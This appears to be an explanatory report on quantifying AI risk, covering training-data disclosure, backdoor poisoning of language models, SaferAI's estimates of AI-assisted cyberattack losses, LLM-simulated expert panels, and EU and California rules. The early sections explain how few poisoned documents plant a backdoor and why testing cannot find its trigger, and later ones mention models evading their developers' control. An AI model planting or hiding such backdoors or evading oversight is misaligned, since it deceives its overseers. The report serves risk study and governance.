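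In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small and roughly constant number of documents was enough to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes, although the larger ones had learned from far more text. The attack didn't get harder as the datasets grew, so the size of a training set is no longer a good argument that it's safe. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is still unclear how easily an attacker could plant something harmful in a commercial system.

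To estimate the expected loss, an assessor would need the probability that the training data contains a backdoor, the probability that someone uses it, and the damage that would result. An assessor without access to the data can only guess the first probability.

In July 2026, AI researchers and two non-profit groups filed a brief in the appeal over California's AI transparency law, arguing that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic facts about its data. Nondisclosure can hide personal information, contamination and illegal material in the data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

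Copyright claims should be easier to price, because courts and settlements attach sums of money to them. Anthropic settled one case with authors for $1.5 billion. A rough estimate for another developer would be

protected works used without permission × probability that a claim succeeds × payment per work

A lawyer could suggest a range for the second and third figures, but the first is in the developer's files. This liability would fall mainly on the developer, though a customer would also suffer if the developer had to withdraw a model or raise its prices. It is separate from the copyright risk that Yu and colleagues estimated for a platform, which came from a model's output.

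### Inspecting the finished house

One could object that none of this matters much, because people can judge a finished product without knowing how its makers built it. Three IBM researchers, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, made a version of this argument in 2022. They thought the best way to reduce risk was to govern an AI system throughout its development, but organisations often have to assess an existing model without information from its developers. They proposed assessing AI models quantitatively, as a home inspector measures a house's energy efficiency after the builders have left or a doctor runs tests on a patient.

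Driverless cars are the best evidence for the view that assessors can measure risk without knowing the training data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate how often Waymo's cars crash without knowing what data had trained the software. If assessors can count the harm directly, training data may help explain the figure, but they don't need it to calculate the figure.

Even where nobody can count the harm, an assessor can write new questions, keep them secret and mark the answers. This solves contamination almost completely, and the assessor doesn't need to correct the old score because the new test replaces it. Dalerci and colleagues did this to test summaries and other office tasks, using nine datasets, six of them private.

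Secret questions about public documents can still favour a model that has seen the documents, which may apply to the German tests based on ministry publications. A company that sends its questions to a supplier's chatbot should also make sure that the supplier does not train on them, because otherwise the questions may no longer be secret when the test is reused.

Private tests can also replace the comparison between a domain's inputs and the training data, though they take longer and cost more. Suppose the insurer divides its letters into 50 types and has experts mark 200 examples of each. At five minutes per letter, that takes 833 hours. If a description of the training data showed that only ten types were unusual, the insurer could start with those and have their results after 167 hours. But the tests won't cover a type of letter that the insurer hasn't thought of, and knowing the gaps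 in the training data might have been the only warning.

For two models that check each other, 2,000 shared questions would be enough to detect the correlation in the earlier example. Independent models would both be wrong on about 5 of them, and the correlated ones on more than 50. A rare mistake that many models share is much harder to detect. If it affects one question in 100,000, then by the rule of three a tester would need about 300,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

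Backdoors defeat this kind of testing. There are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten lower-case letters. If one of them is the trigger, a tester who tries a million at random has less than a one in 100 million chance of finding it. The rule of three doesn't help either, because it assumes that the test questions resemble the ones the model will receive in use. An attacker who knows the trigger will choose it deliberately, and could make a model fail even if it had passed every ordinary test.

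A home inspector has the same difficulty with asbestos inside a wall. Construction records can help inspectors find such hidden dangers. An inspector who knows that builders commonly used asbestos in the decade the house was built also knows where to drill.

Tests can give strong evidence that private or infringing material was in a chatbot's training data, but they can't rule it out. If a chatbot recites a page of someone's medical record, the record was very probably in the data. The record may still be there even if the chatbot refuses a thousand requests for it, and a cleverer request may bring it out. Counting the copyrighted works in the data is even harder, since a model can learn from a book without ever reproducing a recognisable passage.

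### Why publishing the data may not be enough

Full disclosure would not settle all of these questions. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 76,000 years to read a training set of 10 trillion words. Software can search the text for an exact test question or a known person's name, but it can easily miss a paraphrase or a translation. It would also struggle to find a backdoor unless assessors knew what the planted documents looked like.

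Descriptions of the data are shorter but may be unreliable. Orr argues that developers build datasets through improvised decisions and later document them as if the process had been orderly. A developer may report removing "low-quality" pages without saying who decided what counted as low quality. An assessor might find that this decision, rather than the list of sources, explains why a model handles a dialect badly.

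Synthetic data makes training data harder to trace. A developer that trains a model on an older model's answers can disclose every document it used and still not know what data the older model was trained on. The new model may pick up mistakes or private details from those answers. California's law requires developers to say whether they used synthetic data, but an assessor cannot learn from that disclosure which model produced the data.

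Assessors also need to know how training data affects risk. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares these disclosures to the nutrition facts on food. A label that lists the salt in a soup is useful because doctors have studied what salt does to blood pressure. Nobody has established how much a model's error rate on insurance letters changes when the share of Polish in its training data rises from 3% to 6%. Until someone does, even an accurate label will mostly help an assessor decide what to test.

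Developers have legal and commercial reasons for keeping training data secret. Wan and colleagues think that copyright suits discourage openness, since a list of sources could help future plaintiffs. xAI told the appeal court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This is plausible, as developers spend heavily on data. But the judge who refused to suspend California's law complained that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* argues that trade secrets cannot excuse a general lack of transparency.

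The Transparency Index also suggests that secrecy is partly a choice. IBM disclosed all 34 items about how it built its model, including those about data, and still sells the model. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. Regulators expect large banks to understand the development data of the models they buy, and a large bank may be able to get answers in a contract negotiation that the public can't get from a legal summary.

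The case for secrecy is weakest for some of the figures assessors need most. A developer could publish the percentage of a benchmark's questions that appear in its training data without naming its sources. It could also let an outside auditor search the data under a confidentiality agreement, for example to look for patients' records or count the books. Neither would reveal much to rivals, though the audit might still worry the company's lawyers.

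## AI-assisted cyberattacks: nine models that estimate yearly losses

An assessor doesn't need an AI model's training data to test how well it finds software flaws. Turning the test score into a yearly loss is harder, because the loss depends on how many criminals use the model, how often they attack and how much each victim loses. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the French non-profit SaferAI and outside specialists attempted this for nine kinds of cyberattack. They wanted to estimate the uplift, which is how much more harm attackers cause with access to AI than without it.

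### From a scenario to a yearly loss

In the first of the method's six steps, Murray and colleagues chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. They favoured attacks that are already common, and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. Attackers range from level 1, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, to level 5, the top unit of a leading state.

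They then described each scenario as a chain that ends in a loss:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

This is the usual formula for expected loss, with the exposure split into attackers and attempts. To estimate the probability of success, SaferAI divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions under 14 objectives. It assumes that an attack succeeds only if every step does, and multiplies the steps' probabilities together. An attack whose four steps have a 50%, 50%, 40% and 50% chance of success therefore succeeds 5% of the time.

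The third step is to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. The team used crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies, mostly from the previous two or three years, and had an expert review each model. This baseline may still include some help from AI, since OpenAI's GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of the tasks in one of SaferAI's two benchmarks in May 2024.

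The team next looked at more than 20 benchmarks and chose two as indicators of how capable the attackers' AI is. Cybench is a set of 40 security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real flaws that companies had paid people to find. The fifth step is to estimate how each factor changes as AI solves harder tasks.

Here is an invented example. The last column divides the credit for the increase among the factors in proportion to the logarithms of their multipliers, as SaferAI does:

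| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 43% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $60 million | 3 | 100% |

The loss triples although no single factor doubles. If AI raised the chance of success at just one of the four steps from 50% to 80%, the overall probability of success would rise from 5% to 8%.

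The sixth step is to combine the estimates, including the uncertainty in each. Like Enríquez's value-at-risk method, SaferAI's uses Monte Carlo simulation. It draws random values for the factors many times to get an average loss and a spread. Each repetition uses only one expert's estimates, so a pessimist's high figures are not mixed with other experts' lower ones.

Multiplying the best guesses is simpler but often gives the wrong expected loss. Suppose the best guess for the damage is $250,000, but it could be as low as $50,000 or as high as $2 million. SaferAI takes a weighted average of the three figures, as Enríquez does, which gives about $508,000. The expected loss in the example is then $122 million, twice the result of multiplying the best guesses.

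The simulated spread reflects how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss. It doesn't show how bad a single year could be, and Murray and colleagues concede that they should model tail risk separately.

### Nine experts and one scenario

No records link Cybench scores to the number of ransomware gangs, so SaferAI had to ask experts for estimates. It adapted the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. In SaferAI's version, the experts also discuss their answers with each other.

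The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on a single scenario, in which a criminal group of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Each expert estimated ten factors in the scenario at five levels of AI capability, making 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then met online to discuss the results and made all their estimates again.

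A benchmark task defined each capability level. An expert might have to estimate how many groups would attempt such attacks if their AI could solve a given puzzle but nothing harder. The answers show that experts struggled with this strange question. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of a factor.

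The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage. For quantities, their disagreement also grew as the AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's, as people who know they are outliers arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. Some of the nine experts seem to have been too sure of themselves, or not sure enough. The test can't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

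### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI did not have enough experts or money to repeat this for all nine scenarios. For the other eight, the team replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and told it to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

The team also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the nine people. Their probability estimates differed from the humans' by less than 6% on average and by 15% at most. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these estimates together, being 70% lower on both the number of attackers and the damage makes the total 91% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated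 experts'.

Some of that difference may come from a few very high human answers. If eight experts think AI doubles the losses and a ninth thinks it multiplies them by 100, the average multiplier is about 13. Something similar probably happened here, because the average of the humans' simulated losses was higher than at least three quarters of those losses.

The simulated experts also sometimes made the mistake of predicting less uplift from a more capable AI, even though their instructions said that it could do everything the weaker one could. They agreed with each other more than the human experts did, perhaps only because the five roles, all played by one model, were not very different.

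### Seven rises and two falls

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best AI systems for which they had scores in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% on Cybench, and an OpenAI system scored 12.5% on the hardest part of BountyBench.

| Scenario | Attacker's level | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | 1 | Higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft and extortion | 2 | Higher |
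| Theft and sale of passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Attacks that overload a website | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, smaller company | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, large company | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small power utility | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large power utility | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage against an arms maker | 5 | Lower |

AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The team had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The uplift was large for amateur fraudsters but otherwise had no clear relation to an attacker's skill. The importance of the four factors varied by scenario, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important.

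The two decreases in estimated losses are probably errors of the method. An attacker who finds AI a hindrance can stop using it, so access to AI should hardly ever reduce losses below the baseline. The simulated experts argued that current AI would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, and lowered several factors slightly. Because the factors are multiplied, four reductions of 5% lower the total by 19%.

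The second cause is statistical. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the baseline ranges, which can lower the weighted average even when the best guess stays the same. Suppose the baseline for a ransom has a best guess of $1 million and a range of $200,000 to $10 million, which gives a weighted average of $2.4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess but narrows the range to between $500,000 and $1.5 million, the average falls to $1 million and the expected loss drops by 58%.

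They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage, and suggest using the models for comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. Even comparisons require some caution, because the method probably got the direction wrong in two of the nine scenarios. A company that ranked its risks by these results would put ransomware against large firms near the bottom.

### Weak links in the chain

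The baseline comes from sparse data, because attackers don't report their failures, and victims often don't report attacks or never notice them. Suppose police know of 100 successful attacks a year. If there were 2,000 attempts, the probability of success is 5%, and if there were 20,000, it is 0.5%. The baseline loss is the same either way, but AI could raise a 5% probability at most twentyfold and a 0.5% probability at most two hundredfold.

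The benchmarks also match some steps poorly. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests how well an AI deceives people, which is central to invoice fraud, so the study's largest uplift is for the scenario the benchmarks cover worst. The simulated experts justified this uplift by citing AI's skill at writing personalised emails, information that must have come from outside the benchmarks. In the comments under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a plain-language account of the project on the forum LessWrong, SaferAI's researchers say that relying on two security benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation. Some of their human experts had complained that a task had little to do with the step they were estimating.

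Converting a score into a capability level adds another error. SaferAI ranked BountyBench's tasks by difficulty, with the help of a language model, and assumed that an AI that can solve a task can also solve every easier one. The OpenAI system solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. These ranks add up to 113, and since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

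Dependence between the factors is another difficulty. SaferAI accounts for some of it by asking experts for the chance that each step of an attack works given that the previous one did. But the researchers concede that they otherwise treat the factors as independent, although a more profitable attack would surely attract more attackers. Suppose AI is equally likely to leave the number of attackers unchanged or triple it, and the same is true of the damage per attack. If the two are independent, the loss rises fourfold on average, with a 25% chance of a ninefold rise. If they always move together, the average rise is fivefold and the chance of a ninefold rise is 50%. Modelling such links properly would require more estimates from the experts.

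In the models, every attacker has full access to the AI's abilities, without safeguards, and nobody improves their defences in response. Both assumptions make the estimates too high, while the simulated experts' caution probably makes them too low. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

No one can check the totals yet, either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper that explains the method, acknowledges that little data exists on harm that can be directly linked to AI. Yearly crime statistics could show that a forecast is badly wrong, but they probably can't show whether AI has raised ransomware losses by 50%, because sources already give very different values for the same statistic and ransom payments vary greatly from year to year.

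### When the benchmark reaches its ceiling

SaferAI wanted benchmarks that leading models had not yet mastered, so that scores could keep rising as AI improved. Cybench no longer qualifies. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved each of the 35 Cybench tasks it attempted in all ten tries, and called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models.

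BountyBench has the opposite problem, a lack of recent scores. The best results in the original paper, *BountyBench*, were 12.5% for finding flaws, 67.5% for exploiting them and 90% for repairing them. SaferAI used the score for finding flaws. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry, *BountyBench*, still covers only ten AI systems, as many as the paper did. Current models would probably do far better. On CyberGym, another test based on real software, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of known flaws from a description, compared with 67% for Anthropic's previous best model. But without new BountyBench scores, SaferAI's models can't account for any such improvement.

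Anyone updating the models today would therefore have to set every factor that depends on Cybench to its highest level and leave the others at their 2025 levels. The highest level was meant to represent a hypothetical future AI. Its estimates are the least reliable in the models, because the human experts disagreed most about quantities at that level and the simulated experts' estimates were furthest from theirs.

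They also can't measure further progress on those factors. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Because this model can't score above 100% on Cybench either, SaferAI's method would assign it the same uplift as Mythos Preview.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the testing company Irregular released a new test in June and that others are in development. But the existing estimates apply only to Cybench and BountyBench, so SaferAI would have to question its experts again for each new test. If nine people each gave 50 estimates for each of nine scenarios, every round would require about 4,000 estimates.

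The experts would also have to work quickly, because AI's cyber capabilities are growing fast. The UK AI Security Institute measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete reliably. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have exceeded that trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. At the February rate, the tasks that AI can complete reliably would become 55% to 80% longer during the study.

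### Testing panels of language models

Simulated experts could solve the problem of speed if their estimates were good enough. Lorenz and Fritz tested this more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi* (2026) than SaferAI had. They used language models for the whole Delphi procedure, including the mediator who summarises the answers between rounds. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI report, so the test isn't fully independent.

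Their first test used questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to predict it from the other systems' scores. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 simulating the experts, the correlation between predicted and real scores was 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks, where 1 is perfect. The average error was about 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other systems' average score.

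When Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the predictions on Cybench and CyberGym became useless. Restoring the systems' names produced most of the improvement, so the panels were relying on what they knew about which AI models are strong. That is a legitimate use of evidence, but such knowledge will not help much to estimate the number of criminal groups. The test shows that the panels can use some evidence, but it gives much weaker support for estimates of the quantities on which SaferAI's simulated and human experts disagreed.

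The second test compared the AI panels with human experts. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of experts had estimated the chance that an attacker would complete one step with AI's help, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first group by 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. An AI panel can evidently be as close to one group of experts as another group is, but this is a weak standard because the two groups disagreed so much.

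Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study. The panels' estimates were again close to the humans' on probabilities but differed on the number of attackers and attempts. Both models also put the ransom below the baseline, and this time the researchers could identify the cause. The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The question was about the average payment, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel had started from $165,000, the product of the two figures.

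After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every capability level. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human median but were 1.7 times the median at the highest level.

The same misreading may have affected SaferAI's own results. A simulated expert who multiplies the payment by 30% gives an answer 70% too low, which is exactly the largest gap Murray and colleagues reported for quantities. The misreading might also explain part of the odd fall for ransomware against large companies, where the simulated experts lowered the ransom too. Nobody has shown this, though it would be easy to check. Lorenz and Fritz used different language models and repeated only the scenario with smaller companies.

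The panels' plausible ranges were much less reliable, containing the true benchmark score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Different roles played by the same model also gave very similar answers. In the ransomware study, these answers differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the mediator's summary. When different models played the same role, their answers differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. An analyst who wants independent opinions should therefore use several models rather than add roles to one.

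The best argument for AI panels is that anyone can rerun them. Lorenz and Fritz used two AI panels to repeat a well-known study in which 22 scientists estimated how much melting ice will raise the sea. When they added measurements made after the original study, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Reconvening the scientists to do the same would take a lot of work. Being easy to rerun doesn't make the estimates accurate, though. Before the update, both AI panels had put the rise by 2050 under strong warming at about half the scientists' median.

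### Whether to ask for the total directly

In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter questioned the need for a chain, since an expert who knows what a new AI model can do could estimate the yearly damage directly. The expert could also account for things the chain leaves out, such as more criminals taking up a profitable attack or companies spending more on defence.

Other researchers have done roughly this. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the damage from worms, programs that spread between computers on their own, first in the world as it was and then in one where AI that could build them was widely available. In the second case, their median estimate of the total expected damage was two to five times higher, at tens of billions of dollars a year, and the estimated chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The sample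 was small and the uncertainty high. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* used the same approach for epidemics. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities.

SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad one may be imagining different attacks. They cited older research in which breaking a question down gave better estimates, but admitted that they had not tested this for cyberattacks. A single total also doesn't show a security team whether to worry more about the number of attacks or their success rate. The researchers want to use both approaches and compare the results. This seems right, because a large difference between the two totals would show that the chain is missing something.

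Their main defence of publishing such uncertain figures is that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. On the ransom question, for example, Lorenz and Fritz could trace the misunderstanding because they had the human experts' individual estimates and reasons to compare with their own. They could not have done this if the original panel had only called the risk "high".

The commenter thought this could give false comfort. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree about how SaferAI combines the answers, and the published estimates don't show that disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts may also disagree about the total because they have different scenarios in mind.

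SaferAI compares its work to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Critics attacked that study's probabilities, and the American nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. The study was still useful, because it had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the danger than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with such faults. Cyberattacks are harder to model in one respect that the commenter raised, because attackers and defenders, unlike a reactor's pumps and valves, keep adapting to each other.

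## The European code that requires risk estimates without fixing a method

SaferAI chose to estimate the losses from cyberattacks. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies that develop the most powerful AI models to assess and reduce such "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to those models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released the Code on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary tool.

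The code covers severe risks in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of which is kept by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Every company that signs has to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the AI Act's default test, the amount of computing used to train a model, could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

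### What a company has to estimate

For each risk, a company writes scenarios, models how they could lead to harm, and then has to "estimate the probability and severity of harm". These are Kaplan and Garrick's *p* and *x*. But the estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code's examples include a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", and a risk-matrix cell that combines "unlikely" with "high".

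The Code's only numerical example is a matrix cell with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. If a company entered a 1% to 10% chance per year of €1 billion to €10 billion in damage, the expected loss would be between €10 million and €1 billion a year. That range is wide, but a regulator could compare it with another company's range or with later losses.

The company next decides whether the risk is acceptable, and may release the model only if it is. It usually has to define measurable "risk tiers" for this decision. The Code requires companies to define the tiers by what the model can do, and lets them add risk estimates if they choose. A company could set a tier at the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and test for that ability, without estimating how many break-ins would follow or what they would cost. It must justify why its tiers keep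 the risk acceptable and add a safety margin for weak tests and later improvements, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

The rules for testing models are much more exact. Tests have to be reproducible, outside evaluators usually have to take part, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. There are no comparable standards for turning a test result into a probability of harm, the step where SaferAI had so much trouble.

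The Code instead requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for both risk modelling and risk estimation. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but names no method. In their 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what counts as the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues add in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) that neither the AI Act nor the Code explains how to settle competing claims about what is state of the art.

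Eder and colleagues propose three criteria for a method: it should be technically feasible now, its benefits should justify its burden, and independent experts should be able to check it. They want the EU's AI Office to make the formal assessment with advice from a scientific panel, so that developers cannot set the standard just by doing what they already do. Until that happens, a company can use an advanced method and report the risk as a word rather than a number, or use a crude method and argue that nobody has proven a better one. Companies that rely on a state-of-the-art method must record why they chose it, so the AI Office can ask for their reasons.

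This flexibility makes sense because nobody had validated a method that the Commission could have prescribed in 2025.

### California's numbers

California's Senate Bill 53 looks more precise. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The 50-person threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, though people sometimes shorten it to "50 deaths".

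The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

These figures set a minimum severity. For the probability, the law uses only the words "foreseeable" and "material". A 1-in-10 chance of such an incident would surely qualify, but it is unclear whether a chance of 1 in 100,000 would. The law also doesn't say how to estimate the chance. Estimating a probability requires evidence, but lawmakers can choose a severity limit without data because it only expresses which harms concern them most. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that an earlier version of the bill set the limit at 100 people instead of 50.

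The limit also excludes harm that builds up over many separate incidents. If AI agents stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in unrelated attacks, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to $1 billion. Most of the losses in SaferAI's cyber scenarios would probably also fall outside the definition, because human criminals direct the attacks.

Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model of this kind. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because it is hard to prove that a company failed to act "as appropriate".

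The law may eventually produce some evidence about how often critical safety incidents happen. Developers have to report them to the state, usually within 15 days, and from January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services has to summarize the reports each year.

### What developers commit to

The European and Californian rules both rely on safety frameworks that companies write themselves. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33% and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

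SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best competitor on each criterion. It would score 54% overall and 75% on management and oversight, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting limits on acceptable risk. So a company could learn a lot from its rivals about oversight but would find few examples of how to quantify its risks.

None of the 12 companies states how much risk it will accept as a probability combined with a severity. Some frameworks do contain other numbers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks, and the table combines their examples with SaferAI's:

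| Company | Number in the framework | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Severity |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severity |
| OpenAI | A generation of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Capability |
| Meta | Finding software flaws that would take human experts a month or more | Capability |
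| Magic | A tenfold fall in what it costs an expert to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure | Cost to attackers |

xAI would have to add a probability to turn its figure into a limit on risk. For example, it could say that it accepts at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an event this severe. The frameworks are no more exact about safeguards. No company promises, for instance, that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a model's restrictions will succeed.

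Two companies have removed numbers from their frameworks. OpenAI's first framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks, but a later version dropped this. xAI's draft framework contained capability thresholds that were missing from the final version of August 2025. xAI's Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The timing is suspicious, though it doesn't prove that Grok 4 was the reason.

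SaferAI's scores are partly a matter of opinion. The criteria come from an earlier paper led by one of its researchers, and SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. The scores also reflect companies' promises rather than their actions. But the finding that the documents set no probability limit hardly depends on the scoring, because anyone can check it by reading them.

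The scores describe the 2025 frameworks, and Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. There is little sign that companies in general have moved towards numbers since then. In their September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues still describe the companies' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

### Estimating risk in bands

One proposal for filling the gap draws on probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear engineering and spaceflight. Engineers trace the sequences of events that could end in an accident and estimate the likelihood and damage of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) redesigns the method for general-purpose AI.

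A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, unlike a nuclear plant, where an engineer can combine the rates for pumps and valves. So Wisakanto and colleagues begin with a catalogue of an AI system's features: what the system can do, what it knows, which tools and surroundings it has access to, and which areas of society it could affect.

Assessors take one feature at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and look for harms that become possible. For example, they might imagine that a chatbot knew as much about psychology as it plausibly could, and consider how a fraudster could use it. They look for harms from both competence, such as a successful fraud, and incompetence, such as a plan that overlooks a safety rule.

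Assessors then trace each path from the system to the people harmed, working forwards and backwards. They choose a probability band, which might span a factor of ten, rather than an exact figure. If one assessor puts the chance of a scenario at 1 in 2,000 a year and another at 1 in 8,000, both can agree on the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the scenario would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, the expected harm is between 0.01 and 1 death a year. A workbook combines the results for all the scenarios into a report card.

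Bands with numerical limits are better than the colours of a risk matrix because assessors can multiply them. But multiplying the bands also multiplies their uncertainty. Suppose a path has three steps, each with a 1% to 10% chance of happening if the previous one did. The chance that all three happen is then between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, so a regulator could not tell whether it was above 1 in 100,000.

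Wisakanto and colleagues accept this because they care more about covering many risks than about measuring one precisely. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for a first look at a new AI model, since a detailed model of cyber risk like SaferAI's would miss dangers such as the manipulation of voters. But the bands still depend on the assessors' judgement. Reference examples for each level of likelihood and severity should help different assessors choose the same band, but that band could still be wrong.

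### A network for deciding whether a limit is crossed

Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables called nodes. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probability of the second. When analysts learn something about one node, they can use the rules of probability to update the others.

Here is an invented network with three nodes, each of which is either true or false:

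- **Skill:** the AI model can run a major cyberattack without expert help. Analysts think there is a 20% chance of this.
- **Test:** the model succeeds in a simulated attack. A skilled model succeeds 90% of the time and an unskilled one 10% of the time.
- **Disaster:** criminals use the model to do more than €1 billion of damage within a year. The chance is 5% if the model is skilled and 0.5% if it is not.

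One arrow runs from skill to test and another from skill to disaster. Before the test, the probability of a disaster is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%

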